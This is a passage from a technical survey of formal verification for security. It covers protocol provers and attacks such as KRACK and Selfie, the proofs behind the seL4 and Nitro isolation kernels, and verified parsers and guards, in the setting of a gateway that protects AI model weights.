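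If ProVerif exhausts the possibilities without deriving the secret, secrecy holds for any number of sessions. To cover them all, ProVerif uses an approximation that lets the attacker apply each rule any number of times, even a rule for a step that a real participant performs only once. ProVerif can therefore derive an attack that could never happen. It tries to rebuild a real run from the derivation, and if it can't, it reports that it could not prove the property.

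Tamarin models the system's state more exactly. Each step consumes some facts and produces others, so a model can include a key that a device deletes or a counter that it increases. The tool starts from a violation of the property and searches backwards through the steps that could have led to it. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Any branch that becomes a complete run is an attack. The search may also never end, in which case users have to supply intermediate lemmas or guide the proof by hand, which takes skill and sometimes months.

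Ye and colleagues argue that this leaves out the people who design the protocols. Their tool compiles a protocol into a program that a designer can step through, and the translation is checked in Isabelle. They use the program to replay attacks such as Lowe's. The tool may not explore every run, so it is better suited to finding mistakes early than to certifying a finished design.

### Symbolic and computational models

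Both tools usually work in the symbolic model, where messages are formulas and the attacker has only the operations on the analyst's list. In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any efficient algorithm. Security there is a bound on the attacker's chance of success. For key exchange, the attacker interacts with many sessions, picks one, and receives either its session key or a random string of the same length. The attacker then guesses which it was. Its advantage is

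Adv = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1,

which is zero for blind guessing and one for certainty. A proof shows that any attacker with a large advantage could be turned into an algorithm for a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard.

A computational proof can establish how large the parameters have to be, which a symbolic proof cannot. In the symbolic model, an attacker never guesses a nonce, even if the real one has only 16 bits and one guess in 65,536 succeeds. The required size also depends on how much security the proof loses. Suppose a proof bounds the attacker's advantage by q × ε, where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes and ε is the chance of solving the hard problem. With q = 2⁶⁰ and ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is only 2⁻⁶⁸. A "tight" proof avoids most of this loss. *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode* (Davis, Diemert and colleagues) gave the first tight proofs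 for one family of widely used key exchanges.

The computational model also covers attacker operations that nobody thought to list. Lowe warned that his proof fails under cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt long messages, because an attacker may be able to cut {m, n}k into {m}k and {n}k, a step his rules did not include.

A symbolic tool can return a complete attack that combines several sessions and modes of a protocol. When a computational proof fails, the analyst often can't tell whether the protocol or the argument is flawed. These proofs also take so much work that people tend to treat one mode at a time. CryptoVerif automates part of the work but needs more guidance than ProVerif.

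Some results connect the two models. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealised cryptographic library that a symbolic prover can use and that has a provably secure implementation. With it they proved that the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol withstands active attacks when implemented with standard, provably secure cryptography. Such results hold only for operations that the library supports, so analysts commonly use both models for important protocols.

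### Analyses that changed a design

Researchers analysed TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, while the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, was still drafting it. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (Kobeissi, 2019) lists the earlier failures that guided this work, including Logjam, in which an attacker gets both sides to use weak parameters, and SMACK, in which programs accept messages in an order they should reject. The designers removed weak options and simplified the sequence of steps, and analysts then checked the result. Some of the proofs excluded attacks like Logjam even for a server that still supported TLS 1.2.

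The clearest case of an analysis finding a new problem is *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2016). The paper modelled a draft of the protocol in Tamarin and added a proposed feature that would let a server ask a client to authenticate after the connection was open. Tamarin found that an attacker could impersonate a client that had resumed an earlier session. The attacker runs a server that the client is willing to contact, and passes the client's signature on to a different server. As in Lowe's attack, an honest party's answer did not identify the conversation it belonged to. The working group confirmed the problem, and the analysis supported proposals to make the signature cover more information about the conversation.

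*A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* (Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues, 2021) covers both the full exchange and the shortened one for resuming a session, using the computational approach. None of these models includes the whole standard. The annotated model *TLS 1.3 modelled in Tamarin*, which sets the formal rules beside the text of the specification, omits error messages and treats the encryption of ordinary data only coarsely. Analysts have since applied the same tools to other protocols, including SPDM, which the components inside a server use to identify themselves.

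In 2023, the messaging service Signal introduced PQXDH, a key exchange meant to stop attackers who record messages now from decrypting them later with a quantum computer. PQXDH combines the older elliptic-curve method with a key encapsulation mechanism, in which the sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a random secret and an encrypted copy of it. Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues analysed PQXDH with ProVerif and CryptoVerif and found two weaknesses in the specification (*Formal Verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum Key Agreement Protocol for End-to-End Secure Messaging*, 2024).

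One concerned confusion between two kinds of public key. Recipients signed both with the same long-term key, and the specification did not require their encodings to be distinguishable. An attacker might therefore have passed off a signed key of one kind as the other.

The second weakness concerned the encapsulation mechanism, whose usual security definition does not guarantee that a secret is tied to only one public key. An attacker who had compromised one of the recipient's keys could open a secret sent to that key and encapsulate the same secret for an uncompromised key. The two sides would then share a session key but disagree about which public key had protected it.

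Neither weakness was exploitable in the Signal app, because its encodings happened to be distinct and Kyber, the mechanism it used, ties each secret to the public key. But another developer could have followed the specification exactly and built a vulnerable implementation. Signal's designers revised the specification with the analysts to state these requirements, and the analysts verified each change. They verified the written protocol, and showing that the binary on a phone implements it correctly takes a separate proof.

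### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

WPA2 protects most Wi-Fi networks. In its handshake, a laptop and an access point that share a long-term secret exchange four messages to confirm it and derive a session key. Changhua He and colleagues published a proof in 2005 that this handshake keeps the key secret and authenticates both sides. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) decrypted traffic on networks that used the handshake.

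The attack, called KRACK, exploits a rule for resending lost messages. The laptop installs the session key after it receives message 3 and replies with message 4. If the access point doesn't receive the reply, it sends message 3 again. An attacker can block the reply, let the laptop begin sending data, and then deliver the repeated message 3. Many devices then installed the same key again and reset the packet counter to its starting value.

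The counter matters because WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and the counter. If the same key and counter occur twice, so does the keystream s. For two packets p₁ and p₂ the attacker then sees

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ s and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ s, so that c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. Anyone who knows or can guess the first packet can compute the second. Some Linux and Android devices fared worse, because their software had already erased the key from memory and installed a key of all zeros in its place.

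Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack does not contradict the earlier proof, because the attacker never learns the session key and both parties are who they claim to be. The proof did not model when a device installs the key or what happens to the counter. They are right about the theorem, but the attack also shows that secrecy of the key was a poor substitute for the secrecy of traffic that users wanted.

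Vendors repaired their devices by preventing the second installation from resetting the counter, but for nearly three years nobody had proved that such repairs were enough. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built a Tamarin model that includes the counters, key installation, data encryption, the group-key handshake and a sleep mode that also handles keys. It was the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK. They proved that, in this model, WPA2 with the repairs meets its claimed guarantees. Symbolic tools can therefore handle this kind of flaw if the modeller includes the relevant steps.

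### Selfie and the missing setting

TLS 1.3 normally authenticates a server with a certificate, but two machines may instead use a pre-shared key, a secret they already share. The key can come from an earlier TLS session or from outside the protocol, for instance when an administrator installs it on both machines. Within a year of the standard's publication, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack that breaks authentication when the key comes from outside the protocol.

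Suppose A and B share such a key, and each can act as either client or server. A opens a connection to B, but the attacker sends A's messages back to A. A's server side has the right key and answers correctly, so A's client side accepts the answers as B's. The attacker needs neither the key nor the ability to read the messages. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation, on an emulated network where a switch returned each packet to its sender.

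Kobeissi, who had co-written one of the TLS 1.3 analyses, explained how his team had missed the Selfie attack. In their symbolic model, authentication was correct if it connected any two holders of the key, including a client with itself. Their computational model assumed that each key belonged to one client and one server. That assumption ruled out Selfie, but the standard contained no such restriction.

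He also argued that the attack gives little reason to doubt the value of the proofs. He said the proofs had targeted far more damaging attacks, the published papers stated their scope, and an application that received its own messages would almost certainly fail at once. The first two points are fair, but the third depends on the application. Drucker and Gueron were considering networks of peers and proxy servers, in which every node can be both client and server. Suppose two gateways each check every minute that the other is still running. An attacker who has disabled one could reflect the other's requests back to it, and the working gateway would keep receiving valid replies from itself.

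The remedies make the hidden assumption explicit or remove the need for it. Drucker and Gueron extended the computational model to include the missing condition. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which these keys are safe. The most important is that exactly one client and one server know each key and never exchange roles. An operator with hundreds of machines may be tempted to break this rule by installing one key on all of them. Kobeissi was pessimistic about enforcing such a rule and preferred another proposed remedy, using external keys only together with server certificates. *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key* (Housley, 2026) specifies an extension for that combination, which the IETF moved from experimental status to the standards track in July 2026.

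### What "ProVerif: true" can leave open

The TLS and WPA2 teams published models that other specialists studied closely. Many papers on authentication between domains provide much less, often just a screenshot of the verification tool's output with every result marked "true".

*P3CDA* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that lets drones flying into another domain authenticate to its ground stations without revealing their identity. ProVerif returned "true" for all eight queries the paper reports. The drones register over a private channel that the attacker cannot access, so the result does not cover registration over a hostile network. The model contains a single domain authority, which the paper says does not affect the analysis, but this excludes disputes and mix-ups between authorities, which are obvious concerns in a cross-domain scheme. Two of the five authentication queries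 are not injective, so they do not rule out replays, which the scheme relies on timestamps to stop.

The most serious omission is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a long-term key cannot use it to decrypt earlier sessions. The paper claims that earlier sessions stay secret even if a drone's long-term secrets leak, but none of the ProVerif queries tests this, and the scheme's printed equations contradict it.

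Let p be the long-term secret behind the drone's pseudonym and a the random number it picks for one session. The ground station has a public key S and sends a random point B. Both sides derive the session key from

K = a·S + p·B.

The drone's request also includes the signature

σ = p + a·h,

where h is a hash of values that an eavesdropper can see or look up. An attacker who recorded the session and later steals p from the drone can compute a = (σ − p)/h. The attacker then knows every quantity in the formula for K, and can derive the old session key. This is a deduction from the published formulas, not a test of the authors' code, but it takes only a subtraction and a division. The paper's hand-written proof in the computational model does let the attacker obtain p. It then bounds the chance of finding a by the chance of guessing it, and so overlooks the signature.

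Adding the missing query might not have exposed the problem. A ProVerif attacker can perform only the operations that the modeller defines. The paper mentions rules for hashing, for combining strings bit by bit, and for adding and multiplying points on the curve. Unless the model also lets the attacker subtract and divide the secret numbers themselves, ProVerif could have returned "true" for that query too.

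## How is the software that keeps domains apart verified?

A key exchange protects the example gateway only if no other program on the gateway machine can read the keys. The kernel or a hypervisor must prevent this. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Both kernels and hypervisors run in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing contains the damage from a bug. The two most informative cases are seL4, a small general-purpose kernel whose first full proof dates from 2009, and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon brought into general use in its cloud in 2026.

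### From specification to machine code

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe seL4 at four levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification defines the result of every system call (a program's request to the kernel) but not how the kernel computes it.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is the kernel that programmers wrote by hand.
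4. The binary is the compiled C code.

In 2013 the abstract specification had 4,970 lines and the C code had 8,830. The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL. Programmers could run the prototype on a simulated machine and improve the design before anyone tried to prove it correct. They then rewrote the kernel in C to make it faster and to avoid Haskell's supporting software, which is much bigger than the kernel. The prototype is not part of the proof, so a mistake in it cannot invalidate the result.

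One refinement proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and another connects the executable specification to the C code. Together they show functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The work took about 25 person-years, and much of it went into invariants, which are facts that hold in every state the kernel can reach.

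A largely automatic tool compares the binary with the C code, using a detailed model of Arm's instruction set and automatic solvers for many of the proof steps. Because the solvers work outside Isabelle, the parts of the proof chain fit together logically but do not strictly form a single Isabelle theorem. This last step removes the compiler and linker from the trusted computing base, which still includes the hand-written assembly code, the boot code, cache management and the hardware.

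### Capabilities and integrity

Functional correctness alone does not guarantee secrecy, since the specification might permit a leak. seL4 controls access through capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a thread or a page of memory, with a set of rights over it. The kernel stores all capabilities itself, so a program can refer to the capabilities it holds but cannot forge them. Of the six system calls, only the one that gives up the processor works without a capability.

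When the machine starts, the first program holds every capability. It creates the partitions, gives each one its share of the capabilities and then destroys itself. The security theorems apply from that moment on.

Suppose the example gateway has three partitions: an inner driver connected to the weights domain, the guard, and an outer driver connected to the service domain. The inner driver writes answers to a page of memory that the guard can read but not write. The guard writes approved answers to a second page, which the outer driver can read but not write.

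Two theorems from 2011, authority confinement and integrity, apply to this arrangement. Under authority confinement, no sequence of system calls can give a partition more authority than the initial layout allows, provided no partition has the right to pass capabilities to another. Under integrity, a running thread can change only what its capabilities permit, whether it acts directly or through the kernel. An attacker who takes over the outer driver therefore cannot alter the guard.

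### From capabilities to information flow

Neither theorem limits what the attacker can learn. To prove confidentiality, Murray and colleagues first derived an information-flow policy from the capabilities. They defined the extent of a partition as everything that it can learn about directly, either by reading memory or from the kernel's replies. For answers leaving the gateway, the extents are

extent(inner) = {inner}

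extent(guard) = {guard, inner}

extent(outer) = {outer, guard}.

Partition u may send information to partition v, written u ⇝ v as before, if u can change something in v's extent. The inner driver can change its own state, which lies in the guard's extent, so inner ⇝ guard. For the same reason, guard ⇝ outer. But the inner driver can change neither the guard nor the outer driver, so the policy does not include inner ⇝ outer. The list of capabilities therefore gives the intransitive policy that the developer wanted.

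The theorem compares two reachable states, s and t, in which the scheduler's own data are the same. Let r be the partition that is running, and let s′ and t′ be the states after the next step. For every partition p,

if s ~p t, and also s ~r t whenever r ⇝ p, then s′ ~p t′.

If the policy forbids r to send information to p, the integrity theorem already shows that the step leaves p's extent unchanged, which is the "local respect" condition from Rushby's unwinding method. If the policy allows the flow, the proof must show that the kernel reveals nothing beyond the state of r and p. This case took most of the work.

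One of the hardest parts of the proof dealt with the same problem that made the one-request buffer leak. When one seL4 partition signals another, the kernel has to read the channel's state, which depends on what the receiver has done. The channel holds a single word of data, and the kernel merges each new signal into that word, so the channel never fills up and the sender never waits. Murray and colleagues went through every possible state of the channel and proved that the sender sees the same result in each.

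Verification also required proving that no data stays behind when the kernel switches partitions. The Arm version of seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share, and the kernel rewrites it whenever a different thread runs. Data left on that page would have been a covert channel.

### What had to change

The proof required only one substantial change to the C code. The original scheduler chose threads by priority and did not isolate partitions from each other. The new scheduler gives each partition a fixed slice of time in a fixed order and applies priorities only within a partition. No partition can influence when another runs, though every partition may know the schedule.

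In several places the C code made a choice that programs could observe, based on data that the abstract specification left out. The specification therefore allowed either choice, and such freedom can hide a leak, as Morgan's refinement paradox shows. The team made the specification more exact and then repeated the earlier proofs, which took 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

Some leaks remained in the kernel, and the team excluded them by restricting its configuration. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears. A partition that deletes its own capability may be able to tell from the kernel's behaviour whether another partition still holds one. Nobody had explicitly considered this as a channel before the proof. The remedy is to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, where no partition can reach it, so no partition ever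 deletes the last one.

The mechanism for delivering interrupts, the signals devices send when they need service, also leaked information. The configuration therefore turns off every interrupt except the timer's, and drivers must repeatedly check their devices instead. A one-way route cannot use messages that make the sender wait until the receiver is ready, because they carry information both ways.

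Murray and colleagues observe that, apart from these changes, their proof does not make seL4 more secure. It gives users strong evidence about the kernel and a precise list of conditions for using it safely.

### What the 2013 theorem assumes and omits

The information-flow theorem depends on the following assumptions:

- The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly. The separate binary proof removes this assumption where it is available.
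- The kernel's 450 lines of assembly code match their specification, including the commands that manage the caches.
- The boot code leaves the kernel in a valid state.
- The hardware behaves like the model, which has one processor core and no direct memory access.
- The first program distributes the capabilities correctly, turns off the other interrupts and makes the spare copies.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write memory without involving the processor. The kernel's usual controls apply only to the processor's accesses. If the outer driver in the example could program a network card to use DMA, it could make the card copy the inner driver's memory to the network. The theorem would not rule this out, because it assumes that such accesses do not happen.

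Other channels remain even if all the assumptions hold. Partitions can signal by overrunning their time slices, as described earlier, and through shared processor caches, because one partition's use of a cache affects how quickly another can reach its own data. Shared devices can produce similar delays. Emptying or dividing the caches reduces the leak but slows the system somewhat. Time protection, which applies such measures systematically, also depends on the hardware.

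The model could also omit a place where data can be stored. Murray and colleagues imagine moving the kernel to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads and mistakenly never clears. One partition could leave data there for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed because the registers are not in the model. This would violate the assumption about hardware, but only someone who compared the model with the actual processor would notice.

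### Where seL4's proofs hold today

seL4's proofs differ greatly between processors, although people often call it verified without naming one. The project's current list, *Verified Configurations*, gives the following status for the main processors.

| Processor and board | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
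| 64-bit RISC-V, HiFive | Yes, except the fast path | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor support, Jetson TX2 | Yes | In progress | Not yet | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except the fast path | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The fast path is a hand-optimised route through the kernel for common messages. The Sabre Lite configuration also has a proof about the program that distributes capabilities at start-up. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, claims that the binary proof also covers 64-bit RISC-V, but the configuration list does not include it for that architecture. Anyone who depends on that proof would need to ask the project which is right. Two configurations for 32-bit Arm with hypervisor support have proofs of functional correctness but neither of the security theorems.

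No verified configuration of seL4 covers the kernel's start-up or the hardware that restricts DMA, which is called an IOMMU on x86 and an SMMU on Arm. seL4's *Supported platforms* lists Intel's version of this hardware in the row for 64-bit PCs, which is marked "yes" for proofs, but the proofs do not cover it.

The multicore version of seL4 is unverified. The seL4 project does not expect it to satisfy strong intransitive noninterference, and does not support using it with the domain scheduler, the current form of the fixed schedule described above. The existing confidentiality proof therefore cannot apply to the multicore version, because according to the project's proof page, confidentiality holds only between that scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads. In 2024 the seL4 developers planned to verify a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

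These exclusions matter because the project has found defects in the multicore version, in the virtualisation extensions for x86 and in the boot code. An AI developer running the gateway on a typical server, with many x86 cores and fast network cards, would be using an unverified version of seL4. If the same server used a single core, the functional correctness proof would apply, but neither security theorem would. The example gateway sends only a megabyte per second, which a small 32-bit board could probably handle. But ordinary network cards use DMA, so the developer would still have to justify trusting the cards and their drivers.

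### Why Amazon split its hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, and those of different customers often share a server. Since 2017, a program called the Nitro Hypervisor had kept these machines apart. It also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and AWS had not designed it for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the company therefore moved the isolation logic into a new, much smaller component, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

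The design follows the "separation kernel", an idea John Rushby proposed in 1981. The Nitro Hypervisor still sets policy, such as which virtual machines to create, how much memory each one gets and when it runs. But it no longer has its former privileges and must call the engine to carry out any operation that touches a guest's state. The engine checks each request first, so if a bug in the large hypervisor produces a bad request, the engine should reject it.

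According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine mediates all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and input/output devices. It relies mainly on a set of page tables, as Mulligan explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025). A guest's operating system translates the addresses that its programs use into what it treats as physical addresses. The hardware then translates these again, using "stage-two" tables that the guest cannot change, to find the real location in memory. A guest cannot reach a page that is missing from its stage-two tables. Because these tables determine which guests can share memory, the engine keeps control of them away from the hypervisor.

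### How Amazon's proof works

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted form of the programming language Rust without the advanced features that would make formal reasoning difficult. They defined the meaning of μRust programs inside Isabelle/HOL and gave each piece of code a contract with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. The contract requires that if P holds at the start, the code finishes and Q then holds.

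For a piece of code c, a tool works backwards from Q to the weakest precondition, wp(c, Q), which is the least demanding condition that guarantees Q. The engineers then have to prove

P implies wp(c, Q).

Suppose c adds two unsigned 64-bit numbers x and y, and the program stops with an error if the sum is too large. The weakest precondition must include x + y < 2⁶⁴, and the proof fails if the precondition P does not guarantee this. Proving such a contract therefore shows that the code returns the right result and is free of run-time errors, endless loops and mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer. The contracts use separation logic, which allows reasoning about one part of memory without mentioning the rest.

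Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that requests that the engine switch it on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns the error code "AlreadyOn" and leaves everything else unchanged. Even this simple rule needs a long formal statement, partly because the engine must complete several other checks first.

The contracts describe individual operations in detail. For the security proof, the engineers wrote a simpler specification in which each operation is a single step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement, as in the seL4 proof.

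Mulligan summarises the two security properties. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine does not affect the private state of another. Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, checked one step at a time, with an exception for information that a guest is permitted to release. The engine must therefore erase a guest's memory before another guest can use it. Otherwise, the new guest could read the old contents and distinguish two states that differed only in those contents.

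The Isabelle models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by mid-2026. Amazon calls this comparable in scale to seL4. Line counts are a poor measure of the strength of the result, because the same theorem can take far more lines in one style of proof than in another.

### What an observer sees, and what the proof leaves out

The strength of a confidentiality theorem depends on what the observer is assumed to see. In Amazon Science's teaching example, each machine has one public and one private register, and the observer sees only the public one. For the real system, Chong, Dockins and colleagues refer to "an expansive definition of observer monitoring system actions", but their abstract lists neither what the definition includes nor which releases are permitted. Customers need both lists to rely on the theorem, because it would be easy to prove but not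 very useful if the observer saw too little or the release rule allowed too much. Amazon's summaries also don't mention timing, so customers can't assume that the proof covers it.

Chong and colleagues list the operations Amazon has verified: the core requests for managing virtual machines, the power management of guests, various utility requests and part of the handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails. Amazon has not yet verified the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers interrupts to guests. Mulligan had earlier announced correctness "for all operations", which is hard to reconcile with this narrower list.

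The proof's omission of PCI devices matters because PCI is the standard connection for network cards and other hardware that uses DMA. An error in assigning such a device to a guest might expose another guest's memory even if all the verified operations were correct. The engine may well handle devices properly, and Amazon tests its unverified code, but the present proof is too narrow to support InfoQ's (2026) description of the engine as "mathematically proven isolation".

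Like seL4's proof, this one assumes that the hardware is correct. It also assumes that the Rust compiler is correct. Saidi refers readers to a white paper for the remaining assumptions.

Amazon has gone further than seL4 in verifying code that runs on multiple cores, which was hard to avoid because its processor has 192. Its engineers used two additional verification systems, Iris and Verus, to prove the correctness of the engine's locks and other tools for coordinating cores. Amazon Science has left the explanation of how Amazon reasons about concurrent code to a future article. Until then, outsiders can't easily judge how the proofs about locks support the main theorem in Isabelle.

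### Deployment and comparison

Amazon (2025) announced the engine in December 2025 together with Graviton5, its latest general-purpose processor. The first instance types (classes of virtual machine that customers can rent) to use the engine were M9g and M9gd, which became generally available in June 2026. The engine is always on for Graviton5 instances, so customers do not have to configure anything. Amazon did not announce this protection for its other instance types.

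| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A complete small kernel | An isolation layer beneath a larger hypervisor |
| Code size | About 10,000 lines of verified C | "Minimalist", according to Saidi, who gives no line count |
| Models and proofs | About 480,000 lines by 2014 | About 330,000 lines by mid-2026 |
| Properties | Functional correctness on all the processors in the status table; integrity and confidentiality on two | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality for the operations covered |
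| Main assumptions | Hardware, assembly code, boot code and initial configuration; also the compiler where there is no binary proof | Hardware, Rust compiler and others in the white paper |
| Main exclusions | Multicore, control of DMA, fine-grained timing | PCI device management, virtual interrupt controller, some abort handling |
| Deployment | In use for over a decade, in configurations that users choose | On by default for Graviton5 instances since June 2026 |

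seL4 has the stronger proof on its best-supported board, because the proof extends to the binary and the project has published the exact statement of its confidentiality theorem. The Nitro engine's advantage is that its verified component runs on the servers customers use, whereas a buyer of seL4 may find that the theorem applies to a different processor from the one in the product. Outsiders are still less able to check Amazon's claims. The company has released its general proof tools under the name AutoCorrode, and Saidi writes that it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

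The proofs also differ on availability, the property that one program cannot deprive another of resources. seL4's security theorems include it on some configurations. Amazon's list of properties does not, and the unverified hypervisor still decides when each virtual machine runs. An attacker who took over that hypervisor could presumably stop the example gateway, even if the engine kept them from reading the gateway's keys. This weakness is acceptable for protecting weights, because a stopped gateway releases nothing.

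### Other verified isolation layers

Researchers at Columbia University had earlier applied a similar split to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Their version, SeKVM, confines the code that protects virtual machines to a small core, and they used the proof assistant Rocq to prove confidentiality and integrity for a model of the system. Later proofs cover processors whose cores may see each other's writes out of order, which simpler models ignore. When Columbia Engineering announced SeKVM in 2021, it said that formal verification shows there are no hidden security bugs to worry about. That claim is too strong, because a theorem about a model can't justify that much confidence in a running system.

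Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture adds protected virtual machines called realms, whose memory even the hypervisor cannot read. A small piece of firmware manages the realms' page tables and checks the hypervisor's requests, much as the Nitro engine does. In 2022, researchers from Columbia and Arm published a machine-checked security proof for an early version of this firmware, covering its C and assembly code. A customer still has to find out whether a particular chip runs the verified version.

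Most servers that run KVM use the ordinary, unverified version, in which researchers reported guest-to-host flaws in 2026.

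## How are guards and one-way links verified?

Even after proving intransitive noninterference, described earlier, engineers have to show that the guard releases the right data. They do this by dividing the guard's work into stages and stating precisely what each stage must do. A data diode needs a much shorter argument because it doesn't filter data by content.

### One message's path through a guard

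Suppose the developer in the example wants to monitor the accelerators from outside the weights domain. Each of 500 machines sends out a report once a minute with its machine number and a temperature from 0 to 120 degrees. This is about the easiest traffic for a guard to handle, because each field has a short list of permitted values. A report goes through seven stages.

| Stage | What the guard does | What engineers can prove |
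|---|---|---|
| Receive | Copies the bytes into its own memory | It never writes outside the space set aside for them |
| Parse | Splits the bytes into a machine number and a temperature | It accepts exactly the byte strings that fit the format |
| Check | Compares the values with the rules | Its verdict always agrees with the written rule |
| Transform | Replaces the temperature with "normal" or "too hot" | Every output contains the right one of these two words |
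| Rebuild | Writes a new message from the approved values | The new message fits the format and contains nothing else |
| Release | Sends the new message to the service domain | Only messages that passed the check leave |
| Log | Records each blocked message and the reason | Every blocked message produces a record |

These proofs have to fit together. The check stage assumes that the temperature is a number, so the parser's proof has to guarantee it. The release stage has to send the message that the check approved, even if the sender has since changed the original.

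The rebuild stage removes some hidden data. If the reports were text, an attacker in the weights domain could write a machine's number sometimes as 7 and sometimes as 07, and so smuggle out one bit per report. A guard that discards the original bytes and writes its own takes this choice away. In Microsoft Research's *EverParse*, correctness for reading and writing messages consists of two equations, for any message m and any valid byte string b:

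parse(serialize(m)) = m

serialize(parse(b)) = b

Here `serialize` turns a message's values into bytes. The first equation ensures that the receiver recovers the values the guard meant to send. The second gives every message a single valid encoding, so 7 and 07 cannot both be valid.

### Verified parsers in Hyper-V

Hand-written parsers often contain errors that attackers can exploit. In 2019, Linux developers added a missing bounds check to code that parses TCP headers, in a file that had been in the kernel for about 20 years. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce EverParse3D, which generates a parser from a description of the format.

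A TCP header begins with 20 bytes of fixed fields, followed by options of variable length. One field, d, gives the length of the whole header in units of four bytes. The EverParse description requires

20 ≤ 4d ≤ length of the message,

and the options then take up 4d − 20 bytes. Suppose an attacker sends d = 4 to a program that does not check the lower limit. The program computes 16 − 20, which in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic gives 4,294,967,292, and it may read far past the end of the message. EverParse rejects any description in which such a subtraction could go below zero, so the programmer learns of the mistake before the parser exists.

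The tool translates the description into F*, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant. In F*, the description defines both a mathematical function and a program. The function takes a string of bytes and either fails or returns a value and the number of bytes used. The program scans the bytes in order. A theorem covering all such descriptions states that the program accepts exactly the inputs on which the function succeeds, apart from any extra rejections a programmer deliberately adds. The tool then specialises the program to the format and converts it to C.

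The proof also shows that the program never fetches the same byte twice, which matters when sender and receiver share memory. Without this guarantee, a program might read a length of 100, set aside 100 bytes, and then read the length again when it copies the data. An attacker who changes the length to 5,000 between the two reads can make the program write past the end of its buffer.

Microsoft uses these parsers in the network switch of Hyper-V, its hypervisor. The switch runs in a privileged part of the host and receives packets from virtual machines that may be hostile. Swamy and colleagues described nearly 100 kinds of message from four protocols. The tool took 82 seconds on a laptop to generate and check more than 23,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of description. Microsoft would accept at most 2% more processor cycles per byte, and the parsers met that limit. In some configurations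 they were slightly faster than the old code, which made extra copies of the data.

Testers also fuzzed the parsers, sending them malformed inputs, and found no bugs. Several of the fuzzing tools then stopped being useful for testing the rest of the switch, because the parsers rejected everything they sent. Ramananandro claims in *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* that every network packet passing through Hyper-V now goes through these parsers.

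He also estimates that the description took about one person-year to write. Engineers had to work out the formats from old documents and code, and the theorem does not cover that work. The trusted computing base includes the F* checker, an automatic solver, the translator to C and the program that reads the descriptions. Programmers can attach small pieces of code to a field, for instance to copy its value elsewhere. The proof shows that this code uses memory safely but does not show that it computes the right result.

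Swamy and colleagues say that verified parsing does not assure the switch as a whole. It would not assure a whole guard either, because a guard also needs rules about which information may leave, and the switch has none. The parsers correspond to the first two stages in the table. For the rebuild stage, Project Everest's *Verified efficient parsing for binary data formats* lists a 2025 paper on verified reading and writing of CBOR, a compact general-purpose data format.

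### Turnstile

Rockwell Collins, a US avionics company, designed a guard called Turnstile so that the most demanding analysis could focus on a small part of it. *Turnstile* (Bortz, Greve and colleagues, 2007) describes three small Linux computers that connect the guard to a high network, a low network and an audit network, and that run the network protocols and any software the customer adds. Three simple circuits, called data movers, carry messages between these computers and the guard engine. An attacker who takes over the low-side Linux computer should therefore gain only the ability to submit messages for inspection.

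The guard engine runs on the AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins processor with a separation kernel built into its microcode, the chip's lowest layer of instructions. Engineers modelled the microcode and produced a machine-checked proof that the model keeps partitions separate. Reviewers then compared the model with the real microcode. In May 2005 the National Security Agency certified the processor to handle data from unclassified to top secret at the same time.

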